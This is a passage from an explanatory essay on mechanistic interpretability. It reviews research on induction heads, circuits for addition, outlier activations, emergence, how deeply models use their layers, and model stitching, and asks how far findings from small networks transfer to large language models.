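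The large models contained induction heads, and some of these did more than copy. One head in the 13-billion-parameter model attended to the corresponding word in another language when the same sentence appeared in English, French and German. Another handled lists such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", in which the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a colour with a fruit or an animal. It placed about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same kind of pairing. Olsson and colleagues guessed that the mechanism stays the same but compares more abstract features instead of exact tokens, though they couldn't trace the circuits in enough detail to check.

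They also found signs in GPT-2 of a different kind of induction head. In this version, an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and retrieves its *position*, and a later head shifts this position forward by one and attends to it. Since different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, an explanation composed from the parts of one model can be wrong about another model that behaves the same way.

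### What ablations show in larger models

Later researchers ran the missing ablations. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that removing 1% or 3% of heads, chosen for their induction behaviour, substantially impaired few-shot learning, in which a prompt contains several solved examples of a task. Performance on word-sequence tasks with ten examples fell by up to 18.3%. The researchers also removed random heads for comparison.

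Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, added a rival explanation. Given the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, wet:", some heads produce a code for the task, here something like "give the opposite". When researchers extract this code, called a function vector, and add it to the model's activations on a prompt without examples, the model tends to perform the task. Yin and Steinhardt scored every head in 12 models, ranging from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, for both induction and function-vector behaviour.

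The 2% of heads with the highest induction scores hardly overlapped with the 2% with the highest function-vector scores, and in seven models they didn't overlap at all. But a typical top function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90 to 95% of the other heads, and a typical top induction head ranked similarly high on function-vector score. Removing heads by induction score alone therefore damages some of the function-vector mechanism too. When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but kept the top function-vector heads, models with more than a billion parameters performed about as well as they did with random heads removed. Removing function-vector heads but keeping the top induction heads caused a large drop in performance. The two kinds of head mattered about equally in the smallest model, and the gap widened with model size.

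This doesn't refute all of Olsson's results, because the two teams measured in-context learning differently. In Yin and Steinhardt's models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced the improvement in prediction between the 50th and 500th tokens more than removing function-vector heads did. So induction heads recur in larger models and still help predict later tokens, but they aren't the main mechanism for learning a task from examples. Work on small models correctly identified induction heads but overestimated how much of in-context learning they explain.

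Many function-vector heads started as induction heads during training, but no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction heads, the simpler mechanism, help the model learn the more complex function-vector heads. If they are right, a small model may show an early stage of a large model's development.

In October 2026, Kapl, Maile and colleagues reported ablations in models of up to 3 billion parameters (*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*). They compared an ordinary 36-layer model with one that began with four layers and grew to 36 by repeatedly copying blocks of four. Each copy then trained separately. A third model ran some of its layers twice. All three trained on the same 100 billion tokens.

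Most of the strong induction heads in the grown model descended from heads that were already induction heads when the model was shallow, so the small network's mechanism appears in the large one because the training procedure copied it there. Removing the heads with the highest induction scores hurt few-shot performance and the prediction of later tokens more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. Function-vector heads remained important. All three models apply 36 layers, so depth alone does not determine how much a model depends on induction heads.

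The same experiment shows a weakness in the measure that Olsson and colleagues used. The looped model improved more between early and late tokens than the ordinary model did, partly because its early predictions were worse. Its predictions were still worse than the ordinary model's at the end of the text.

### The same algorithm with different heads

Induction heads are also components of larger circuits. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues tracked such circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, over 300 billion tokens of training. In larger models, with up to 12 billion parameters, they measured only performance. One of their four tasks was to choose "Mary" after "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The others were to choose a pronoun that fits a name, a verb that agrees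 with its subject, and, in a sentence about a war, a year that comes after the one given earlier.

In the circuit for the first task, induction heads and duplicate-token heads first provide information about the repeated name, John. A second group of heads uses this information to steer attention away from that name. Name-mover heads then copy the remaining name, while copy-suppression heads reduce the probability of the repeated one. Tigges and colleagues tested each step by ablating the heads responsible for it and comparing the effect with that of ablating every head that could have contributed. The responsible heads accounted for more than 70% of the effect in the final step and generally more than half in the other steps. These shares stayed fairly stable through later training and were also high in the larger models.

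The individual heads were less stable. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began to move names after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion, when other heads took over. The model could still do the task, and it used the same steps. A circuit diagram made at one point in training can therefore show the wrong heads for a later point, even if it still describes the algorithm correctly.

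The match across sizes wasn't exact either. The circuit in the 160-million-parameter model contained no duplicate-token heads, though the circuits in the other models did. Copy-suppression heads improved performance on this task in Pythia, but earlier research had found that they hurt it in another model. The number of components in a circuit also tended to rise with model size, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task. A description of the steps can therefore stay short while the list of components that carry them out gets longer. This is mildly encouraging for efforts to understand large networks, but only if someone can work out which components belong to which step.

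Tigges and colleagues chose these tasks because they were simple enough for small models and other researchers had already studied them. They warn that harder tasks, with more possible solutions, may show different trends. All their models also came from one family with the same architecture and training data, which should make similar mechanisms more likely.

### What justifies extrapolating to another model

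How far findings like these extend depends on what we mean by "the same mechanism". Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways parts of two models can correspond: they may do the same job, occupy the same place, appear at the same point in training, connect to the same kinds of parts, or lie in the same region of weight or activation space. Trott considers only the first strictly necessary for saying that two circuits perform the same function. By that standard, the two kinds of induction head count as the same, even though they work with different heads.

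Trott tested two of the other correspondences on attention to the previous token, which the first half of an induction circuit needs. He used Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with nine training runs of each size that differed in random seed (the number that fixes chance elements such as the starting weights). At 16 points in training, he gave the models English stories and measured how strongly each head attended to the previous token.

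Strong attention to the preceding token appeared at a very consistent point in training, after about 1,000 steps (2 billion tokens), and a single curve accounted for 95% of the variation across all the models. The layer where it appeared was less consistent. In the smallest model, the strongest heads were in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others, though all the runs had the same architecture and training data.

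Larger models developed this attention slightly earlier and more steeply, and reached a higher peak. Some of the difference may come from the measure, because Trott tracked only the strongest head in each model. Pythia has 48 heads at 70 million parameters and 384 at 410 million, so the larger model has more chances to contain a strong one. He also measured only where the heads attended, not whether the model used the information they retrieved, so the results don't show that the heads performed the same function.

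Trott compares extrapolating from one model to another to drawing a conclusion about a population from a sample. A researcher has to say which population the claim covers and which properties of a model predict the mechanism. Those properties could include its architecture, size, training data and initial weights. If researchers learn that a mechanism depends on the data but hardly on size, they have a reason to expect it in a larger model trained on the same data. Finding it in two convenient models gives much less reason, because the models that companies and laboratories release aren't a representative sample.

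Trott also suggests that mechanisms like induction heads are the most likely to recur, because they work directly on tokens and help predict the next token, which every language model is trained to do. The same operation can also extend from exact repetition to more abstract similarity. There is less reason to expect a mechanism suited to one artificial task to recur.

### Addition in one layer and in large language models

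Addition is one mechanism that first became clear on an artificial task. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda and colleagues explained how a one-layer transformer adds numbers modulo 113. Furman cited this network as evidence for his hypothesis. In modular addition, numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so 50 + 80 gives 130 − 113 = 17.

The network represents each number a as an angle 2πka/113, for a few whole numbers k, and adds numbers by adding their angles. With k = 1, each unit corresponds to about 3.19 degrees. The numbers 50 and 80 become 159.3 and 254.9 degrees, which add up to 414.2. That is a full turn plus 54.2 degrees, the angle for 17. To add the angles, the network uses identities such as

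cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

The network then scores each possible answer c by adding up cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) over its values of k. For the right answer, every term is 1.

A single value of k would separate neighbouring answers poorly. With k = 1, an answer that is off by one scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network in the main experiment used five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. When the terms for all five are added, the right answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores about −2.

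*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong et al., 2023) calls the earlier method the "clock" and describes a second method for the same small task, which averages the two points on the circle instead of multiplying their coordinates. The midpoint of points at angles α and β lies on the line through the centre at angle (α + β)/2, which is enough to recover the sum. But the midpoint's distance from the centre is |cos((α − β)/2)|, so the signal almost disappears when the two points are nearly opposite. Other values of k can make up for this. Small changes in the architecture or the initial weights determined which method a network learned, and some networks used several at once.

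In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for similar structure in three language models with 6 to 8 billion parameters (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B). They reported that the models represent the numbers from 0 to 99 on a kind of helix that combines a straight line with circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100. When they intervened on these representations, the models' answers changed largely as expected. They proposed that the models add by a version of the clock method, in which attention heads bring the two numbers together and MLPs produce the helix for the sum. They did not work out exactly how the MLPs do this.

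*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, found what looks like a different division of labour. The study used attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another on a given prompt. For 36 + 59, one path produced an estimate near 92, while another computed from the final digits, 6 and 9, that the answer ends in 5. This second path relied on features that worked like entries in an addition table. Together, the two paths gave 95.

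The circular representation of numbers carried over from the small network to the three mid-sized models. Haiku also has a path that handles the last digit, which is addition modulo 10. But the periods changed. Periods of 10 and 100 suit decimal notation, while the small network's values of k have no special relation to it. The large models also have to track how big a number is, which modular addition never requires. It isn't clear that they all calculate by rotation. There are only 100 pairs of final digits, compared with 12,769 pairs of numbers modulo 113, so memorising a table may be reasonable for final digits but inefficient for addition modulo 113. Someone who knew only the one-layer network would have good reason to look for circles in a large model, but could not have predicted the path that estimates size.

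### Finding what small models taught researchers to look for

Searching for circles in large models was sensible, but it also shows how knowledge of small networks influences what researchers find. Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by what they do on repeated random tokens, because the original analysis of the weights was too difficult in large models with MLPs. Because this test looks for heads that resemble those in a two-layer model, it can't find a mechanism that no two-layer model has.

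Ranking heads by a score makes the problem worse. Every model has a top 2%, even if none of its heads does much of what the score measures. In a model with 48 heads, the top 2% is a single head, and in one with 1,024 it is about 20. An ablation can show that these heads matter more than random ones. But if they also contribute to another mechanism that nobody has scored, the result will overstate the importance of the scored one. Yin and Steinhardt could correct the earlier account because they had a second mechanism to compare.

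A large part of a model may also go unexamined, even if researchers find many induction heads in it. Elhage and colleagues noted that MLPs contain about two thirds of an ordinary transformer's parameters, and that many attention heads interact with them. They concluded that methods for attention alone can explain less than a third of the parameters.

Automation removes only some of this bias. Tigges and colleagues found their circuits with an automatic search, so they didn't have to decide in advance which heads to include. But they still chose the tasks, and all four were simple enough for small models. The search therefore couldn't have found a mechanism for something that only a larger model can do.

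## Properties that appear only with more size or depth

If some properties exist only in large networks, a search guided by small ones will miss them. Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument from emergence relies on such properties, and researchers reported several in 2022 and 2023. Later work has changed how researchers understand most of them.

### Outlier activations

Engineers often save memory by storing a model's numbers as 8-bit integers, which is called quantization. A simple method assigns 127 to the largest number in a group and rounds the rest to the nearest step between −127 and 127. If the largest number is 3, the steps are 0.024 apart and rounding does little harm. If a single outlier raises the largest number to 60, the steps are 0.47 apart and small values in the group, such as 0.2, round to 0.

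In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) blamed such outliers for the failure of 8-bit storage in large language models. They counted a dimension as an outlier if it reached a magnitude of at least 6 in a quarter of the layers and at 6% of the token positions. From a model with 6 billion parameters to one with 6.7 billion, the share of affected layers rose from 65% to 100%, and the share of affected positions from 35% to 75%. At the larger size, a text of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 outlier values, all in the same six dimensions. Setting the outlier dimensions to zero raised perplexity (a model's uncertainty, expressed as a number of equally likely next tokens) by 600 to 1,000%, compared with 0.1% for seven random dimensions.

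Dettmers and colleagues found that the spread of outliers emerged abruptly when plotted against model size but grew smoothly when plotted against perplexity. They suggested that trends in smaller models might reveal it in advance. The models on either side of the jump also differed in more than size. The smaller was EleutherAI's GPT-J, the larger came from Meta, and the two teams used different training software.

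Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, ran a cleaner comparison by training the same architecture many times and changing only a few settings. In models with 6 billion parameters, quantization reduced performance by 1.36% when weight decay was 0.001 and by 0.09% when it was 0.1. The 16-bit number format used during training also affected the loss in performance. With the best settings, they trained a model with 52 billion parameters whose average score changed by less than 0.3% when quantized. OPT-66B, a Meta model from 2022, had lost about 42% on some of the same tasks after quantization.

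Size still mattered. Ahmadian and colleagues began with models of 410 million parameters, saw hardly any damage from quantization, and had to move to 6 billion before the settings made a visible difference. This damage is also not the same as the spread of outliers. With the cut-off of 6, they found no outliers in any of their variants, and adjusted versions of the count didn't clearly predict the damage.

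Results from later models mostly suggest that size alone does not make outliers harmful or inevitable. *Outliers and Calibration Sets have Diminishing Effect on Quantization of Modern LLMs* (2024) repeats the original test and finds that outliers hurt only OPT-6.7B, while Command-R, with 35 billion parameters, lost almost nothing. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) tests a redesigned layer at 7 billion parameters. Kurtosis, which measures how far extreme values dominate, stayed below 10, compared with over 600 for the standard design, and the redesigned model predicted text equally well. The run covered only 6 billion tokens, but that was long enough for extreme outliers to appear in the standard model.

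Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters from scratch again and again, changing one thing at a time:

| Version | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, 100 billion tokens | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| No weight decay | 12,275 | 10.4 |
| 200 billion tokens | 1,848 | 9.5 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 520 | 9.8 |
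| Extra normalisation, with input normalisation only for queries and keys | 92 | 10.0 |

At a nearly constant size, the largest activation varied by a factor of more than 100, while the quality of the model hardly changed.

Training time matters as well. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (October 2026), McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos ranked the activations at one token by magnitude and looked for the largest gap between neighbours. In Pythia-410M, the values above and below the gap were almost equal early in training, but by the end they differed by a factor of about 17. A researcher who compared a briefly trained small model with a thoroughly trained large one could easily mistake the effect of training time for an effect of size. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) reports that much of this growth can be predicted from a model's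 architecture, though its timing is harder to predict.

McClendon and colleagues also compared three training runs of Pythia-410M that differed only in their random seed. The runs had none of their three largest dimensions in common. So a claim about a particular dimension may not hold if the same model is retrained with a different seed, though a claim about what the large values do might.

### Explaining the outliers by their parts

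Sun and colleagues traced the large values in Llama 2 7B through the network, and their account is a good example of a composable explanation. The first token of a text can attend only to itself, so the attention heads apply the same fixed linear map to it in every text. This turns its residual stream towards a particular direction. The MLP in the second layer squares the stream's component along that direction, strongly amplifies the result, and adds it to a few dimensions of the stream. Later layers typically add only a hundredth or a thousandth as much to those dimensions, so the large values persist. In the second-to-last layer, another MLP cancels them by adding roughly their negative.

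In between, every layer rescales the stream before using it. If one number in a stream of 4,096 is 3,000 and the others are around 1, rescaling turns them into about 64 and 0.02. Later layers therefore receive nearly the same vector whatever the first token was. Many attention heads use this vector as a default. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so when no other token is relevant, the head can put most of its weight on the first token. Researchers call a token used this way an attention sink.

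This chain runs through almost the whole network, but it has only a few links, and each can be described in a sentence or two. So a property can be more prominent in large models and still follow from a short description of their parts. A test also supported the explanation. If the large values are useful because normalisation turns them into a constant vector, changing the normalisation should make them unnecessary. The last two rows of the table show that the values became much smaller after this change.

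The sinks themselves hardly weakened, however. Sun and colleagues measured their frequency at 46% in the standard model and between 42% and 61% in the versions with altered normalisation. Those versions must produce sinks in some other way, so the account of Llama 2 7B explains only part of what happens in them.

### Is the jump in the model or in the measurement?

Wei and colleagues popularised the word "emergent" in 2022 for abilities that small models lack and larger ones have. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues questioned whether the sudden jumps in ability came from the models or from the metrics. Suppose a ten-token answer counts as correct only if every token is right, and errors are independent. The probability of a correct answer is then the accuracy per token raised to the tenth power. If accuracy per token rises from 80% to 90% and then to 99%, the share of correct answers rises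 from 11% to 35% and then to 90%, so a steady improvement looks sudden.

A jump on such a test is therefore weak evidence that large models contain a new mechanism. A smooth curve is also weak evidence against one, since Tigges's group saw a model keep doing a task while the attention heads responsible for one step changed. Researchers have to look inside the model to find out whether a mechanism has changed.

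### Following flipped labels

Some changes in behaviour are harder to attribute to the metric. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Wei and colleagues gave language models prompts containing solved examples with swapped labels. In a task about film reviews, for instance, favourable reviews would be labelled "negative" and hostile ones "positive". They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the examples perfectly would score 0%, one that ignored them would score as well as usual, and one that guessed between two labels would score 50%.

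The ability to override prior knowledge appeared as models got larger. Larger models followed the swapped labels, so their accuracy fell below chance, while smaller ones relied more on what the words normally mean. The GPT-3 models were in between, with accuracy that fell to chance but not significantly below it, even when every label was swapped.

A gradual change inside a model could produce this reversal. For example, if prior knowledge contributes +3 to the log-odds of the normal label and the examples contribute −2, the sum is +1 and the model gives the normal label a probability of 73%. If the examples' contribution grows to −5, the sum is −2 and the probability falls to 12%. Both mechanisms exist from the start, and only the effect of the examples gets stronger. This is only an illustration, since the experiment measured answers and not internal contributions. The function-vector heads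 of the previous section, which matter more in larger models, are a plausible source of the examples' contribution, but that is a guess.

Training also affects the ability to follow flipped labels. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, weakened this ability. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that training on examples with arbitrary symbols as labels restored it. Although this training contained no flipped labels, models of every size then followed them much better than instruction-tuned models of the same size. On some datasets they did much better than guessing, which the instruction-tuned models never did.

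More recent evidence suggests that small models still do poorly at the task. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), about 52% of small models' answers on two sets of film reviews matched the flipped labels, roughly what guessing would give. The paper also reports an "override rate" of exactly zero, which it treats as a paradox. The rate must be zero because it counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible when the two differ.

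The flipped-label results are the sceptic's best evidence so far, because large and small models do behave differently. Someone who studied only small models with standard training would underestimate how easily a few examples can override what a large model has learned. But this difference doesn't show that the large model contains a new kind of part.

### Truth as a direction

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) concludes that "at scale" language models represent truth linearly, meaning that true and false statements separate along some direction in the activations. The evidence comes from visualisations, simple classifiers trained on activations, and interventions.

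The linear encoding of truth may usually appear "at scale", but it doesn't require a large network. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) produced it in a one-layer transformer by training on text in which true statements tend to occur with other true statements, and false statements with other false ones.

Keeping track of truth helps a model predict such text. Suppose half the documents contain only true statements and half only false ones, and the model must predict the next word after "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of Japan is". If it ignores the first sentence, its best estimate of the probability of "Tokyo" is 50%. If it detects that the first sentence is false, it can lower that estimate to almost zero, and after a true sentence it can raise it to almost 100%.

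The small network first memorised individual facts and only much later learned to separate true statements from false ones. This suggests why the direction might be clearer in large models, since a model that has memorised few facts has no basis for identifying false statements. Ravfogel and colleagues found supporting evidence in pretrained language models, but they describe their account as one way the structure can arise, and large models may also represent truth for other reasons.

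In this case, a tiny network was informative about large ones, but only after researchers knew what to look for. They found the structure in large models first and then built a small model to explain it. Induction heads, by contrast, were found in small models first.

### How much a trained network chains its layers

Depth, apart from size, may affect whether findings from small networks hold for large ones. An 80-layer network could build results on top of one another over more steps than a two-layer network can, or it could perform many short computations side by side. In 2016 Veit and colleagues described networks with residual connections as collections of short paths.

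The earlier example of 50 layers that each contribute 0.02 makes this plausible. More than half of the routes from input to output pass through at least 25 layers, but routes through more than three layers account for less than 2% of the output. When routes are weighted by their contribution, the average route passes through about one layer. If each layer contributes 0.25 instead, the average rises to ten. So researchers can't tell from the number of layers how long the important chains are, and have to measure them.

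One way is to swap neighbouring layers. Suppose two layers add a(x) and b(x) to a stream x. Then

normal order: x + a(x) + b(x + a(x))
swapped: x + b(x) + a(x + b(x))

If neither layer responds to what the other adds, both expressions equal x + a(x) + b(x) and the swap changes nothing. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) reviews studies that found language models tolerate skipped and swapped layers surprisingly well, except near the beginning and the end. One team removed half the layers of a model with little effect on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, but all of these studies found that mathematics was much more sensitive. Swapping neighbouring layers also doesn't test interactions between distant ones, such as the two MLPs in Llama 2 7B that create and cancel the large activations.

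Csordás and colleagues therefore looked at every pair of layers, mostly in Llama 3.1 70B. They skipped layer s and measured how much the contribution of each later layer l changed:

‖c_l − c̄_l‖ / ‖c_l‖,

where c_l is what layer l normally adds to the stream and c̄_l is what it adds when s is missing. Skipping a layer in the first half changed later contributions considerably. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less, although it affected the final prediction about as much. The later layers seem to work largely independently of one another to adjust the probabilities of the next token.

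The contrast was sharper when they skipped a layer only at earlier tokens and measured the effect on later ones. Skipping a layer in the second half had almost no effect, except for a few layers at the very end. Some decline is inevitable, because a layer's output can reach later tokens only through attention heads in the layers above it, and late layers have few layers above them. But this doesn't explain why the effect fell so sharply around the middle.

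Csordás and colleagues also compared two separately trained Qwen 2.5 models, one with 28 layers and one with 48. For every pair of layers, they fitted a linear map that predicted the larger model's residual stream from the smaller one's. Layers at the same relative depth matched best. They concluded that the deeper model mostly does the same kind of computation in smaller steps. This is encouraging for applying findings from small models to larger ones, but it shows only which layers match best. The larger model could still perform computations that the smaller one lacks, and these could be part of what the maps failed to predict.

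### More recent measurements of depth

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended this work to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used three markers for the point where a model stops building features and starts refining its prediction. One is where layers switch from mostly erasing what is in the stream to mostly strengthening it. The other two decode the stream at each layer as if it were the final one and compare the result with the actual prediction. One of these marks where the difference falls below half its maximum, and the other where the five likeliest tokens first overlap by more than 30%. For the instruction-tuned models on school mathematics problems, the markers fell at these fractions of the total depth:

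| Parameters | Layers | Switch to strengthening | Difference halved | Top five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 28 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 7 billion | 28 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 14 billion | 48 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 32 billion | 64 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Hu and colleagues emphasise that the fractions hardly change with size. The models in the first two rows differ in size but have the same number of layers, so comparing them shows the effect of size without a change in depth. The larger model switched to strengthening at the same point as the smaller one, but its prediction settled later.

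The columns conflict on how much of the depth is in use. The first suggests that about a quarter of the layers only refine the prediction. In the last, the predictions of the three larger models barely resemble the final ones until the last 5% of the layers, so these models don't seem to finish their work halfway through. The decoding method may partly explain the conflict, since a stream can contain the answer before it is in a form that the output step can decode. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. In one case, the halfway marker moved from layer 20 on one task to layer 1 on another.

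They also compared ordinary models with versions trained to write long chains of reasoning, and easy tasks with competition mathematics. Neither the training nor the difficulty of the task consistently changed how much of their depth the models used. If these models do longer computations on harder problems, they seem to do so by writing more text.

### Two-hop questions

Chaining two facts requires a model's components to come in the right order. To complete the prompt "The capital of the country where Chopin was born is" without writing out any reasoning, a model has to retrieve "Poland" from "Chopin" and then "Warsaw" from "Poland". Attention heads have to bring the first result to the position where the answer will appear, and an MLP that can turn a country into its capital has to come after those heads.

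The order of the layers can make this fail even when the model has both facts. Suppose a model with 40 layers looks up capitals only in layers 15 to 20. The lookup works if the model has identified the country as Poland by layer 12, but not if it does so only in layer 25, because a transformer can't go back to earlier layers within the same pass. It would need another copy of the capitals in its later layers. Writing "Poland" down avoids the problem because the word then enters at the first layer and passes through all 40.

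A correct answer doesn't prove that a model took both steps. Chopin and Warsaw often occur together in text, so the model might have learned a direct association between them. Researchers have to look for the intermediate result and check that changing it changes the answer.

Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku found such an intermediate result when the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas became active and helped to produce "Austin". Csordás and colleagues cite this study as evidence for mechanisms that span several layers, but they found no sign that models use more depth for longer questions.

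To test whether Llama 3.1 8B works through a problem in order across its layers, researchers replaced the residual stream at one token and one layer with an uninformative average and checked whether the answer changed. In arithmetic problems, all the numbers mattered until about the middle of the network. If the model worked in order, the numbers for later steps should have mattered until later layers. The results for a two-hop question were less clear, but there too the second half of the network contributed little.

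For a broader test they used a depth score,

d = Σ l·e_l / Σ e_l,

where e_l measures how strongly layer l affects later tokens. A higher score means that the important layers lie deeper. If layers 10 and 20 matter equally, the score is 15, and if layer 20 matters three times as much, it is 17.5. The score didn't rise with the number of hops in a question or with the difficulty of mathematics problems.

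Csordás and colleagues take this as evidence that the models don't break problems into parts and combine the results. That conclusion seems too strong. Two steps can easily fit into the first half of a deep network, and a model can take them without using more layers than it does for one. The score also doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so a model that fails at long questions could have the same score as one that answers them efficiently. And there were only 20 questions for each number of hops. The results are better evidence against long chains of steps that grow with the problem than against short chains.

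Training can affect whether a model uses deeper layers for later steps of a problem. Csordás and colleagues trained models with 244 million parameters only on mathematics, and these models did so in the few examples they examined. The effect was stronger in a design that applies the same layers repeatedly, so that knowledge used early is available again later. It was also stronger when the models weren't trained to predict the wording of the question. Fine-tuning a Llama model on the same kind of problems mostly did not produce this effect.

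### When findings from shallow networks should transfer

In this last comparison, the small specialised models chained their steps across layers, while the large general ones apparently didn't, at least not in a way that depended on the problem. Someone who studied only the small models might therefore overestimate how much step-by-step computation a large language model does in a single pass. The usual worry is the opposite, that small networks lack properties found in large ones.

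As a rough guide, the evidence on depth suggests that a mechanism with two or three steps, such as an induction head, has a good chance of recurring in a deep network whose layers mostly make small, independent additions to the residual stream. Shallow networks are a worse guide to tasks such as mathematics, where performance breaks down when researchers remove middle layers. Performance on these tasks seems to depend on the order of the layers, and a two-layer network may have no counterpart to the later steps.

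When a model writes out its reasoning, much of the chain of steps leading to its answer is in the text. The text may contain thousands of tokens, each produced by another pass through the same layers. If each pass uses only short chains of computation, findings from shallow networks may help explain individual steps, but they will do little to explain how an early mistake in the text affects the final answer.

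## Joining parts that were trained or identified separately

Csordás and colleagues fitted a linear map that predicts one Qwen model's residual stream from another's. This doesn't show whether a model could still perform its task using the predicted stream in place of its own. Model stitching tests this directly. Researchers join the first layers of one trained network to the last layers of another, freeze both, and train only a simple layer between them. If the joined network performs about as well as the originals, its first layers seem to do the same job as the ones they replaced.

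### Stitching two networks together

Write B_≤ℓ for the first ℓ layers of network B, A_>ℓ for the layers of network A after layer ℓ, and s for the layer between them, called the stitch. Then

stitched network = A_>ℓ ∘ s ∘ B_≤ℓ
stitching penalty = error of the stitched network − error of A

The stitch has to be flexible enough to translate between the networks but too weak to do the task itself. Two networks might compute the same features but store them in different units, in which case joining them directly would fail, but a linear map that reorders the units would work. A stitch with many layers could learn the task alone and hide that the front contributes nothing. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, mostly used one linear map, applied identically at every position in an image. As a check, they stitched in the front of an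 untrained network. The penalty was high, especially when the untrained part had many layers.

Stitching together two trained networks with the same layout but different starting weights added at most 3% error at any layer. This held for several architectures, and a similar result held for networks trained on separate sets of images. The front of a network trained without labels could replace the front of one trained with labels, adding up to 5% error. Bansal and colleagues had considered whether every network has its own incompatible internals, like a snowflake, or whether all successful networks are alike, a possibility they named after the opening of *Anna Karenina*. Their results favoured the second.

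A better front could also improve a weaker network. Layers trained on 25,000 images raised the accuracy of a network trained on 10,000. The front of a wide network improved a narrow one, but not vice versa. This suggests that the wide network represents what the narrow one needs and more, so studying only the narrow one would miss something. However, the networks differed in width by at most a factor of eight, and they all classified images.

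In a further experiment, the team trained the first three and last three layers of a classifier on only 5,000 images, froze them, and then trained the middle layers on the full set. The resulting network's accuracy was within 2% of the original's.

### What a successful stitch shows

A small penalty is good evidence only if a stitch between different computations would fail. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that such stitches often succeed. In small image classifiers, they could stitch a late layer of one network into a much earlier position in another and still reach high accuracy. They suspected that the stitch was producing some other input that happened to give the right answers, rather than the input the receiving layers normally get.

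Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, tested this by stitching networks to themselves and comparing two ways of training the stitch. Task matching, the usual method, adjusts the stitch until the joined network gives the right answers. Direct matching adjusts it until its output resembles the activations that the back half normally receives. They then checked which layer gave the best stitched network at each position. The best match for a layer should be the layer itself within one network, and the corresponding layer between two networks with the same layout.

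| How often the expected layer came first | ResNet-18, same network | ViT-Ti, same network | ResNet-18, two networks | ViT-Ti, two networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task matching | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Direct matching | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Guessing | 12.5% | 8% | 12.5% | 8% |

ResNet-18 is a convolutional image classifier, and ViT-Ti is a small image transformer. With task matching, a layer of ViT-Ti often looked less similar to itself than to some other layer. Training the stitches must have caused this, because each one started from the direct match, which passed the test. Balogh and Jelasity attribute the failure to stitches that produce activations unlike those the back half of the network normally receives, but that still lead it to the right answer. Direct matching is more reliable within a network, but between two image transformers it did little better than guessing.

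Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, joined networks that they had trained to use different information. One test used images of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, where either the digit or the colour was enough to give the answer. One network had learned to use only colour and the other only shape. They joined the front of the colour network to the back of the shape network, and the combined network did better than the shape network alone at every layer where they made the join.

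Some information about shape could still have passed through the colour network, so Smith and colleagues removed the digits. They trained a network on plain patches of colour and stitched its front into a network trained only on grey digits. The joined network identified the colour class correctly every time. They also replaced the front with random noise, grouped into one cluster per class, and fed the noise into a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Accuracy was below 5% when the noise entered at the first two positions they tried, but between 96.6% and 100% at later positions.

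This is possible because of the clusters. Ten random vectors in a space with many more than ten dimensions are almost certainly linearly independent, so a linear map can send each of them to any target. The stitch only has to send each cluster to a region that the back half assigns to a different class. Using the same map at every image position makes this harder, but evidently doesn't prevent it. However, a network trained on images with altered textures could not be stitched into an ordinary ImageNet network with the accuracy the team required.

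The tests with plain colours and noise trained the stitch on a task that the back half had never learned. Bansal's team didn't do this, so these tests show what a stitch can do, not what happened in the 2021 experiments. The test with coloured digits is closer to the original method and harder to dismiss.

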